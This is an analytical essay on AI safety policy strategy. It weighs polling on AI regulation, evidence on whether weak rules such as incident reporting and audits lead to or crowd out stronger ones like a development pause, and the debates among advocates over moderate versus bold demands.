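- In an Associated Press-NORC poll in October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.
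- In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll the same month, 57% said AI was bad for society. A third saw a high risk that it would cause human extinction, compared with 73% who saw a high risk of it hacking secure computers (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).
- Most Republicans and most Democrats in that second poll thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech news report.

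These three poll results suggest that weaker rules have broad majority support, and that a politician who believes voters want AI companies left alone is wrong. They don't show that voters want a pause, because a person who thinks AI is moving too fast might want audits, a pause, or only a warning label.

In the most careful of these surveys, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) questioned 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They first asked, "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" and found strong agreement in every country. They then showed people pairs of invented proposals and made them choose between the two. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally.

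People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it prioritised safety over innovation, roughly four times the effect of either of the other features. None of the proposals included a pause or a ban, so the result shows that people tend to favour safety, but not whether they would support measures that strong.

Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than other people did. If legislators and policy experts judge the public by the people they know, they will probably underestimate how much it wants caution, and may therefore misjudge the chances of a strong measure. But the preference for international rules was missing in the two countries most needed for a global pause. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Experts who doubt that either public is demanding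 a treaty are therefore pointing to a real obstacle.

### What if the pessimists are right?

The simplest rival explanation is that groups call a pause infeasible because powerful people won't allow one. After Amodei's September essay, Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, takes these responses as a sign that the slowdown won't happen. It seems unlikely that either government's position depended on an AI safety group's opinion. Trump had called the warnings a hoax, so more optimism from Anthropic about a pause probably wouldn't have won him over.

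Pessimism could matter more to people planning for after Trump. A Democratic staffer deciding what to put in a bill for 2029 has to guess what will be possible by then, and may well ask the experts. Donors also decide years in advance which organisations to build. If they conclude that a pause is hopeless, there may be nobody ready to draft one when the chance comes.

Elmore's account is an unusual record of such predictions, though she is a campaigner. She says the Berkeley experts who dismissed a pause also told her that extinction was too "weird" for a mass movement and that politicians would avoid it. They and much of the technology industry treated progress as something like a law of nature. She thinks people forget how unthinkable an idea used to be because they remember always having been slightly ahead of their time. She draws a comparison with gay marriage, and recalls that hardly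 any of the older people around her supported it in 2000.

The experts seem to have been too pessimistic about public opinion, but they haven't yet been wrong about the result, since the United States still has no law that pauses AI development. Elmore says opinion moved quickly despite the experts' scepticism, which suggests that their predictions have limited power to keep an idea unthinkable. AI systems that broke into other companies' computers probably did more to change minds than either the experts or their critics.

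Honest judgements about feasibility can also go out of date. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalled that transparency laws had once felt like all that was possible, but he now wanted binding rules. Such a judgement may have been reasonable at the time, but it does harm when other people keep repeating it after conditions have changed.

False optimism also does harm. If a group tells legislators that a pause can pass, and the pause then loses badly, legislators will be less willing to believe the group's estimate of support for an audit bill. Supporters who expected to win may give up. A moderate group that relies mainly on its reputation for sound advice has more to lose than a protest group does.

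However, a group can avoid false optimism by saying what would have to change for a pause to be feasible, instead of simply declaring it infeasible. According to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic report, a single company that stopped alone would achieve much less. A real pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with some way to verify it. Stating these conditions is no more hopeful about the present than calling a pause infeasible, but it gives people something to work on, such as verification methods, and lets them check later whether the obstacles are still there.

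Lifland would rather find out whether an international slowdown is realistic by trying to negotiate one. He thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to reach a deal. If China proved determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. A failed attempt would use up some of the American lead over China, which Amodei would presumably consider too great a risk. Lifland argues that making the risk from AI very small will take many years of slowdown. The lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States probably needs a deal with China anyway.

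## Do weak AI rules lead to stronger ones or take their place?

A group that wants a pause on AI development but can't get one soon must decide whether to support a weaker measure that could pass, such as a reporting law. The group should support the law, and might even make concessions to get it passed, if it would make a stronger law easier to pass later, but may do better to oppose it if legislators would then consider AI dealt with. Much of the disagreement about what to ask for stems from different guesses about which would happen.

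Weak AI rules can lead to stronger ones through a ratchet, in which each small measure is hard to reverse and makes the next one easier. They can also crowd out stronger rules by reducing support or pressure for them. One law can have both effects. For example, it could provide an agency with staff who want more powers, while also giving voters the impression that someone is dealing with the danger.

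### What a small law leaves behind

Suppose a state requires AI developers to report serious incidents. The state hires people who understand AI to read the reports. They find that some reports are late or vague, and they ask the legislature for the power to inspect. The reports also give legislators real accidents to cite. Each company has already hired compliance staff, so it can meet the next requirement more cheaply, and it may want its rivals to bear the same costs. If the next law requires audits, auditing firms will have a reason to defend it.

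Weak AI rules can start to lead to stronger ones even if nobody favours a strong law yet. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid overregulation for now but build the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They still recommend transparency rules and more government expertise, because their preferred way of slowing automated AI research would be impossible without such preparation.

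The Hugging Face breach is some evidence that incident reports lead to demands for more regulation. OpenAI told both the European Union's AI Office and the public about the breach, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which also mentions doubts that American state laws would cover such events. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) use the summer's incidents to argue that the law must cover what companies do with a model before release. But they could have made that argument from OpenAI's public disclosure alone, so it's hard to give the European reporting duty much credit for it.

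Weak rules can also be undone before they lead to stronger ones. One argument for the reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 order was that a later government could expand the office that collected the reports instead of having to create one. The duty lasted less than 15 months before Trump rescinded the order. An act of Congress would be harder to remove, but Congress passes few laws, many of them large packages, so a modest federal AI law might not be followed by another for years.

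### From California's reports to Illinois's audits

The clearest tightening of AI rules so far happened from one state to another. California settled for SB 53, which doesn't require outside audits. Less than a year later, on 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires audits, published safety plans and incident reports. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the drafters of SB 315 took much of it from the California and New York laws.

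From 2028, Illinois's law will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. It sets rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest, and publication of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It goes beyond California's whistleblower protections by requiring companies to run an anonymous reporting process and give the employee who made the report monthly updates. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)).

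*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits check only whether a company has complied with its own published standards. A company that promises little can therefore pass easily, and the prospect of an audit might persuade a cautious lawyer to make the promises vaguer.

Still, this is roughly how a ratchet would work. Companies first published safety plans voluntarily, then California made the plans compulsory, so when Illinois voted on audits, there were already plans for auditors to check. The vote was 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to anintent (2026), a website that credits NBC News. These margins suggest that audits had become uncontroversial in Illinois.

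California's law may not deserve all the credit for Illinois's audit requirement. Audits were an old demand, and Illinois may simply have been a friendlier place to make it. The Hugging Face breach can't have helped, because the legislature had already voted in May. In New York, California's law seems to have had the opposite effect, helping to weaken the RAISE Act. A governor who wants to weaken a bill can cite a milder law as precedent, but a legislature that wants to go further can also start from that law, since companies already have to follow it.

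No California agency gained power in this process, either. Illinois copied a text, which differs from an agency gathering evidence and asking for more authority. Copying can still extend a law's reach, however. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes their laws as essentially a national framework. At the signing, Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026).

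### The nudge and the carbon tax

The evidence for crowding out is better controlled, though it comes from subjects other than AI. A nudge steers people towards a choice without forbidding the alternatives. Some critics worried that governments would substitute nudges for stronger policies. Richard Thaler, an economist who helped make nudges popular, replied that he saw no evidence of anyone treating them that way. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein recall in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that this exchange prompted their experiment.

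The researchers asked people to imagine they were policymakers deciding whether to adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could only accept or reject the tax. Others could also adopt a nudge that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. This second group could choose either policy, both or neither, so the nudge didn't prevent them from choosing the tax. In later experiments, the researchers instead varied whether people decided on the tax or the nudge first.

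| Experiment | People | Support for the tax alone, or when it came first | Support for the tax with a nudge available, or after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online sample | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the same experiment | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Description stresses the tax's cost | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Cost stressed, energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Cost stressed, retirement savings nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
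| Order varied, online sample | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Order varied, policy school alumni | 321 | 76% | 59% |

The drops in the second and third rows could be due to chance. But the average drop in support across all the environmental experiments was 0.30 of a standard deviation, about twice the gain that moderate groups got from another group's radical tactics in Simpson and colleagues' experiments. A weak policy reduced support for a strong one only when both addressed the same problem. The retirement nudge made no difference to support for the carbon tax, so people weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

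The alumni showed crowding out despite their training in public policy, and so did the subset who had worked on policy. That subset's result is probably the most relevant to a legislative aide.

The nudge clearly reduced support for the tax, but the tax had no clear effect on support for the nudge. In the online experiment that varied the order, 87% supported the nudge when they had considered the tax first, compared with 84% when they considered the nudge first, a difference that could easily be chance. If AI policy works the same way, campaigners for a ban have more reason to worry about an audit bill than the bill's sponsors have to worry about the campaign for a ban.

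In a final experiment, support for the tax was 70% when it came first and 60% when the nudge came first. But support for the tax was 72% when people learned that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions, and 73% when they learned that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. Neither piece of information reduced support for the nudge.

That suggests a bill's sponsor could correct voters' false comfort by saying plainly how little an AI reporting law does. But the industry would hear this too, and it isn't obvious that the sponsor could do this in one speech without raising companies' fear that the law would lead to stricter ones.

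These decisions were hypothetical, and people made them within minutes. They can show that offering a weak policy reduces support for a strong one, but not what happens after a weak law has been in force for three years and its reports have started to alarm people.

### Promises instead of laws

Companies can offer voluntary promises, which are weaker than even a weak law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary environmental programmes reduce demand for government rules. In experiments with voters, activists reached with the Audubon Society's help, and government officials, fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The activists' reaction is notable because one would expect them to see through a public relations exercise.

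The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported the effect only when nearly all companies joined. This makes sense if people want regulation mainly for the companies that won't behave without it. One prominent firm's refusal to join a voluntary scheme may therefore raise support for regulation more than the other firms' participation lowers it.

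### What became of the facial recognition bans

In 2019, campaigners were asking governments to ban police from using facial recognition, and San Francisco became the first large American city to do so. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, write in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that several technology companies then switched from resisting regulation to claiming to support it. In 2020, Washington state passed a law on facial recognition with Microsoft's support. Brennan and her co-authors say it prescribed optional audits and consultation, while many advocates had wanted a ban. The law also generally required police to get a warrant for continuous tracking, but it still let them use the technology.

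Washington's weak state law on facial recognition didn't prevent local bans, since it left local governments free to go further. King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies from using the technology in 2021, and voters in Bellingham approved a ban later that year. The state didn't adopt a statewide ban in the next few years, and we can't know whether one would have passed in 2020 if Microsoft had opposed all regulation.

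The bans themselves were less permanent than campaigners hoped:

- New Orleans banned police use in December 2020, then allowed it for violent crimes in July 2022.
- Virginia in effect stopped local police from using the technology in 2021 and let them use it under conditions a year later.
- California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023.
- San Francisco kept its ban, but its officers sometimes asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

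So neither kind of rule was a dependable first step. Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed San Francisco in 2020, which suggests that a strong rule in one city can lead others to adopt one, but fear of crime reversed some of the strong rules within two years. A pause on AI development could be just as easy to reverse if voters blamed it for lost jobs or a Chinese breakthrough.

Public anger also moved Microsoft further than the Washington law had. During the protests over George Floyd's murder in June 2020, the company said it would not sell facial recognition to American police until there was a national law.

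### An accord with no penalties

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is more like the programmes in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments than like any statute. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

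Most of the leading American developers are part of the accord, which brings it close to the condition under which voluntary schemes weakened demand for regulation the most. A senator who wants to avoid voting on an audit bill can now say that the companies already have auditors. A president who dislikes regulation can also cite the accord to justify a veto.

There was little sign of this effect by the end of November. MacCarthy and Beier published their call for legal rules eight days after the signing. October polls still found wide support for government oversight of AI, and in November Representative Trahan proposed a stricter version of her audit bill. But her party had just won control of Congress, which could easily have hidden some loss of support. A pollster could get a clearer answer by telling half the respondents about the accord before asking all of them about an audit law.

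The accord might also be a first step. If companies hire outside auditors and get used to them, a law that requires audits will cost them less, as happened with safety plans in California. But companies can drop the practice before a law requires it. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause shows how quickly a company can abandon a voluntary promise.

### Can a weak rule be worse than none?

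Brennan and colleagues argue that weak regulation can be as harmful as no regulation if it makes the industry's behaviour look legitimate without changing it. They were responding to a newspaper article in which Dario Amodei opposed the moratorium on state AI laws and called for a federal transparency standard. They were worried because his proposal looked like a reasonable middle ground next to the moratorium.

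They call disclosure rules necessary and urgent, but they also want testing before release, limits on the use of personal data, and bans on the worst uses of AI. They most fear a federal law that requires disclosure and stops states from requiring more. Such a law would block stronger state rules even if everyone still wanted them. Illinois could add audits to California's model only because no federal law prevented it.

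Their warning looked more plausible in October 2026, when Anthropic's draft bill combined modest federal duties with preemption. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to critics that preemption should be narrow and should come in exchange for a national policy stronger than what individual states can achieve. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Cimino said the company would revise the text. Cimino also noted that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere, so a federal bill without preemption may not be possible.

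A strict rule can also be weak in practice. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) discusses a form of licensing in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe, and halt development if they aren't convinced. Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, says that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so the auditors would be relying on judgement while under heavy pressure to let companies continue. He expects that "AI companies continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

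The approval could make this worse than having no rule, because a legislator who hears that a model might be dangerous can assume that an expert has checked, when she would otherwise have to wonder. An incident-reporting law carries less of this risk because it doesn't certify anything, and a steady supply of reports tends to make people more worried.

Westover would still accept domestic limits, such as a six-month delay before companies can use a new model for AI research, as a stopgap on the way to an international ban. In *How to pace the US frontier*, his colleagues Lifland, Halstead et al. (2026) likewise think it may be good to start with domestic regulation and expand it into an international agreement. They too believe weaker rules can lead to stronger ones, but want the first rules to slow AI down.

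### When half a loaf is worth taking

Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush*, complains that some people who want targeted rules on catastrophic AI risks oppose each bill that would create them. Hypothetical numbers can illustrate the proverb in his title. Suppose a strong law would give 100 units of protection and has a 10% chance of passing if campaigners hold out for it. A weak law on offer now would give 20 units, but accepting it would end any chance of the strong one. Holding out gives 10 units on average and accepting gives 20, so campaigners should accept the weak law even though it completely crowds out the strong one.

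The next table gives the smallest share of the strong law's protection that a weak law must provide to be worth accepting. The last column assumes that the weak law cuts the strong law's chance of passing by a fifth, about the proportional drop in support for the carbon tax in the first experiment. That column is only an illustration, because support in a survey isn't the same as a chance of passing.

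| Chance of the strong law without the weak one | If the weak law ends that chance | If it cuts the chance by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 25% | 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |

When a strong law is unlikely, a weak one is usually worth passing for the protection it gives now, unless it would greatly reduce the chance of a strong law later. If the weak law makes a stronger one more likely, there is no reason to refuse it. Refusing makes more sense when a strong law is close to passing, or when the weak law would preempt state laws that already protect people, because it might then add no protection or even reduce it.

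The calculation also assumes that the offer won't return. California got a second chance a year after the veto of SB 1047, so campaigners who hold out may lose less than it seems. But a year is a long time if AI is improving as fast as many of them believe. Someone who expects a catastrophe before 2028 will see almost no value in Illinois's audits, because the audits won't have started by then.

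## Why do AI safety advocates disagree about what to ask for?

People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe give each other opposite political advice, even though most of them fear that advanced AI could kill everyone or take control away from humans. Some push for audits and incident reports, some for a halt to AI development, and some think separate groups should pursue each.

### Small wins

In a 2024 forum post, an AI policy advocate made the basic case for modest demands. Policymakers have little time, so they judge a proposal quickly, by whether its backers seem credible and whether others agree. A group that asks for something wild makes itself and its allies look unreasonable, while a small win can start a ratchet toward stronger measures. The advocate's model was the American farm lobby, which quietly makes friends with everybody and collects more than $10 billion a year in subsidies.

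The advocate also gave an example of the damage, a 2023 Time magazine article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote that governments should be willing to destroy illegal data centres by air strike. People in policy circles kept bringing up "bombing datacenters" afterwards. Sometimes it seemed to make a milder idea look reasonable, and sometimes they used it as proof that everyone worried about AI wants crazy things. The article apparently produced both contrast and assimilation, and the advocate doubted that the benefit outweighed the harm.

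A commenter with long experience in Washington replied that Congress now passes so few bills that most of them are huge, which favours large requests. This objection only partly works, because huge bills also carry many small provisions. Another advocate had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoys them in meetings, and none of them complained about radical ideas. The closest complaint was about visitors who don't know which committee has to approve their proposal and get upset when nothing happens. This is some evidence that ignorance damages an advocate's credibility more than ambition does, although policymakers may be too polite to tell a visitor that her ideas are absurd. But a more ambitious request also gives an advocate more to get wrong. A new licensing agency, for example, needs far more approvals than a change to an existing reporting rule.

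### A pause by another name

Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, would keep much of the ambition of a pause but change the wording. He points out that the most effective opponents of housebuilding in England call themselves the Campaign to Protect Rural England rather than Pause Housebuilding. In the 1940s they helped shape a planning system that rarely gives builders permission.

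He suggests that AI campaigners could ask for the equivalent. Companies would have to prove that a model is safe before releasing or even training it, and pay for independent audits, environmental assessments and compensation for people who lose their jobs. If no company could meet these conditions, development would pause without anyone having to argue for a pause.

Clare is asking for a strong measure in mild language, because required permission before training is a licence. His argument supports modest wording more than modest laws. The wording may also help less than the housing example suggests. Rethink Priorities, a research group, found in 2023 that 70% of Americans thought AI should be regulated, while 51% would support a pause on AI research. Regulation was clearly more popular, but a majority still supported a pause when the poll called it one.

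The plan also has a drawback. Opponents already accuse AI safety groups of using modest bills as a disguised way to ban AI, and a group that demanded tests it expected every company to fail would prove them right. Clare answers that most of his readers want the benefits of AI and would be delighted if companies passed, but someone who thinks no company could pass can't give that answer.

### The pause that might actually pass

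Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, wrote the most forceful recent version of the "bad politics" argument. In spring 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction. Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* treats the bill as one version of a pause and argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose it.

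He worries more about Congress passing a domestic pause without an international treaty than about it passing no pause. He thinks only an alliance of left-wing and right-wing populists could get a pause through Congress, and its members who worry about jobs, energy or the power of big companies have larger lobbies than those who worry about extinction. With an election coming, the alliance would pass the domestic part and leave the treaty for later. Investors, chips and researchers would then move to other countries, perhaps under governments that voters can't influence. He therefore thinks a partial pause could make the world less safe than no pause, whereas a partial climate law still cuts some emissions.

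Leicht also doubts that this radical flank helps moderates, because none of them was proposing a milder version of the same policy. Moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the bill within hours. He expects condemning a pause to become an easy way for other legislators to prove they aren't against technology.

Some of Leicht's argument has dated since the spring. The bill that Sanders announced with Casar in September targets superintelligence directly, so the text has kept the concern about extinction that Leicht feared it would lose. The FRONTIER Act now looks much like the moderate counterpart that was missing, since it addresses catastrophic risk through audits. But as Leicht would have predicted, its sponsors still don't present it as the milder version of a ban.

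Leicht's own plan starts with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection. Governments would then build a closely supervised market for outside auditors, and finally write narrow rules to fix whatever the auditors find. Illinois adopted an audit requirement a few months after he proposed it, so the plan is making progress. *contra leicht on ai pauses* replies that people propose a pause because they consider measures like these inadequate. Leicht compares a pause to reshuffling the cards when we already hold a good hand, and the reply objects that a pause is meant to gain time to improve the hand. That describes the purpose fairly, but whether one country's pause gains any time depends on what developers elsewhere do meanwhile, which is Leicht's point about the treaty.

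### An audience that notices when you bluff

Shlegeris (2025), in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, argues that working for modest changes encourages careful thinking, a benefit that doesn't depend on passing laws. He studies cheap safety measures that AI companies could adopt and spends much of his time trying to persuade their staff. The staff know the subject well, so they notice if he bluffs and challenge weak steps in his arguments. He asks for specific things and can see whether anyone does them. He often expects to change his own mind. Campaigners for a halt mostly talk to people who know little about AI and whose attention they have to grab, and he thinks this makes many campaigners careless.

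A volunteer for PauseAI disputed part of this description, saying that one recent campaign was about specific testing commitments Google DeepMind had broken, and that the organisers had thought about how the company's staff would feel. The volunteer conceded that it was hard to get real two-way conversations with people inside the companies.

Yudkowsky replied that moderates are people selected for holding moderate-sounding beliefs, and that sounding moderate doesn't make a belief true. As evidence, he cited two estimates from people at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. One put the median date for human-level AI at 2050, and the other put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. Commenters corrected a detail in his account of the second estimate, and he accepted the correction. They also pointed out that someone can hold extreme beliefs and still use moderate methods,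 as Shlegeris, whose whole argument is about methods, seems to do.

Yudkowsky's criticism still matters if moderates' methods slowly change their beliefs. A person who spends years asking companies for measures that are easy to adopt has a motive to believe that such measures are enough. Shlegeris accepts that moderates can become too friendly to the companies, and thinks that working inside one carries a substantial risk of this. He also says that the advantages he describes aren't a strong reason to think moderates are right about strategy, and that he is excited about many radical projects.

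### Saying what you believe

Nate Soares argues the opposite in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks listeners copy the speaker's attitude, so if an advocate mentions extinction as though it were embarrassing, the listener treats it that way too. He describes a dinner where he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official answered that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

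Soares's other evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This is better than most people would have guessed, but praising a book is much less risky politically than voting for a ban. Soares himself reports that most elected officials declined to comment and that the members of Congress who praised it privately wouldn't do so in public. By September 2026, a few members had gone much further than an endorsement and put their names on a bill to ban superintelligence, although by then they could also point to the Hugging Face breach.

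SB 1047 shows why stories like these settle so little. Soares had advised its drafters to say much more clearly that AI could cause extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, a friend of his who had helped write it concluded that a slightly weaker version might have passed, while Soares concluded that the message had been too timid. He thought it natural that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI rules as red tape for a normal young industry, because nobody who really expected everyone to die would ask for annual safety reports. This understates the bill, which would also have forbidden dangerous releases. Soares admits, however, that the veto fits both theories.

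The argument continued in the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. Shlegeris asked who would have switched from opposing SB 1047 to supporting it because it was stronger, and said the companies certainly wouldn't have. Soares answered that, as far as he remembered, he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but to do more good for the public conversation. They broadly agreed that a stronger bill wouldn't have won more votes, but Shlegeris was judging the bill as a law, while Soares was judging it largely by its effect on public conversation.

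Others go further than Soares. In 2026, one campaigner compared the concessions made on SB 1047 to the appeasement of Hitler, arguing that the companies had accepted every concession and attacked the bill anyway. The milder reception of SB 53 is evidence against this view.

Candour can also fail with the wider public. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Of the AI harms that participants read about, human extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. The trial took place before the summer's incidents, which may have changed how people respond to such warnings. This finding and Soares's could also both be correct, because his evidence comes from officials and prominent people, who might react differently from the average adult.

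### Inside and outside

Holly Elmore's 2023 case for public campaigning is compatible with moderates being right. She divides political work into an inside game, working within the institutions one wants to change, and an outside game, putting pressure on them from outside. At the time, nearly all AI safety work was part of the inside game. People did research, advised officials or took jobs at AI companies.

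She had previously worked in animal advocacy, where the division is much older. Direct Action Everywhere, a radical group, breaks into factory farms at night, removes animals and films the conditions. The Humane League asks food companies for specific welfare commitments, and protests when it needs to. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, can praise the meat producer Tyson Foods for investing in a start-up while the Humane League campaigns against it. Tyson has more reason to talk to the Good Food Institute because dealing with the more confrontational groups is worse.

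Elmore thought AI could work the same way. An outside evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has to worry about losing access to its models. If the public distrusted the companies enough, the companies might beg evaluators to come in. She added that campaigning needn't take people away from other work because it draws on different skills, and gave herself as an example, since she hadn't worked on AI safety until she could campaign for a pause.

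The comparison is weak in two ways. Food companies negotiate because a boycott or an ugly video drives away customers, whereas most pause campaigners want a law, which AI companies can fight for years. Outside pressure campaigns on AI are also still small. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the biggest protest PauseAI had held, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people.

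Elmore herself identified the main risk, that AI would become a partisan issue. Her nightmare was that Trump would say he wanted to "Pause AI" and his opponents would reject the idea because of him. Roughly the reverse has happened, since Trump calls the warnings a hoax and the best-known bill for a halt comes from two politicians on the left. Elmore thought a broad coalition would help keep the issue from becoming partisan, but Leicht objects to exactly such a coalition. Elmore's more recent writing is still about moving opinion. She thinks forgetting helps make a shift in the Overton window permanent, because people stop defending a position they no longer remember holding.

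### When the flank attacks the small win

A division of labour only works if the outside group doesn't attack the inside group's bill. A campaigner who had worked for cage-free egg farming made this point in a discussion of AI activism. He said that radical groups that attacked the meat industry in general may well have helped the reform, but in his experience those that called cage-free eggs a scam did not. They reinforced a belief that the change was meaningless, although he cited evidence that it cut the hours hens spent suffering by nearly half. Another participant, who had been arguing for more pressure of every kind, changed his mind about attacks on incremental reforms after reading this.

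The research on radical flanks doesn't cover radical groups that call the moderates' proposal a sham. Simpson and colleagues varied what a radical group demanded and how it protested, but not whether it attacked the moderate group's proposal. The usual explanations of flank effects suggest that such attacks would hurt the proposal's chances. A legislator who votes for an audit bill wants credit for acting on AI, and a campaign that calls the bill worthless undermines that credit. The industry also has less reason to accept a weak law if radical groups promise to keep fighting anyway.

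Some weak bills are worth opposing, such as a federal bill that would replace stronger state laws with modest duties. If a reporting bill wouldn't override stronger laws, an advocacy group could call it far too weak and still ask legislators to vote for it. This lets the group keep making its larger demand without losing the bill any votes.

### Same politics, different choice

Two advocates can agree about all the political evidence and still make different choices. Suppose a weak law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and a strong law would cut it by 20. A campaign for the strong law raises its chance of passing by *g* points and lowers the weak law's chance by *l* points. If the benefits simply add up, the campaign reduces the expected risk when

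20*g* > 2*l*, which means *l* < 10*g*.

So a gain of one point in the strong law's chances justifies a loss of up to ten points in the weak law's chances.

Suppose both advocates think that a pause campaign would raise the strong law's chance from 2% to 3% and lower the weak law's chance from 60% to 45%. The first accepts the figures above. By her estimate, the campaign would gain 0.2 points of risk reduction (1% of 20) and lose 0.3 points (15% of 2), so she works on the weak law. The second thinks the weak law would cut the risk by only half a point, because companies would publish their plans and otherwise change nothing. By his estimate, the campaign would still gain 0.2 points but lose only 0.075, so he campaigns for the pause. Better forecasts of the votes wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because it is about how much the weak law would reduce the risk.

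Beliefs about whether passing the weak law would make the strong law more likely later (the ratchet) or less likely (crowding out) have a similar effect. If the strong law is worth 20, raising its chance by 5 percentage points adds 5% of 20, or 1, to the weak law's value, and lowering its chance by the same amount subtracts 1.

| What an advocate believes about the weak law | Its total value, in points of risk | Loss in its chances that a one-point gain for the strong law justifies |
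|---|---|---|
| It cuts the risk by 2 points and leads no further | 2 | 10 points |
| It also makes the strong law more likely later | 3 | About 7 points |
| It also makes the strong law less likely later | 1 | 20 points |
| It barely touches the main risk | 0.5 | 40 points |

With an expected loss of 15 points, advocates who hold either of the first two beliefs should avoid the pause campaign, and those who hold either of the last two should join it. Advocates should therefore probably spend more time debating whether audits and reports reduce the main risk than debating the Overton window. The question about audits and reports is partly technical. Advocates who think known safety measures would work if companies applied them have reason to value rules that require this, while those who think nobody knows how to control a superintelligence will see little use in an audit that confirms a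 company followed its own plan.

### How much time is left

Short timelines can favour modest demands as well as bold ones. Suppose there is an even chance that dangerous systems arrive before any strong law could pass. The strong law's expected value then falls from 20 points to 10. If a weak law that could pass this year is worth 2 points, raising the strong law's chances by one percentage point justifies lowering the weak law's by at most five.

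Brundage had wanted comprehensive AI regulation in the United States by the end of 2025. When that didn't happen, he argued in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that the only realistic goal was to get the basics done quickly. He hoped that they might remove 80% of the risk for 20% of the effort. He isn't sure this is possible, and if it isn't, the lack of time is not an argument for the basics.

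Short timelines also weaken the case for small wins as first steps, since building up to a large measure takes several rounds of legislation. The 2024 post accepts this for timelines of about three years, when pursuing even a 2% chance of an adequate policy might be better. For timelines of five years, it says that winning small measures in 2024 and 2026 would put campaigners in a better position to win a large one in 2029. Since 2024, California and New York have each enacted a small measure and Illinois a larger one, but Congress has passed none.

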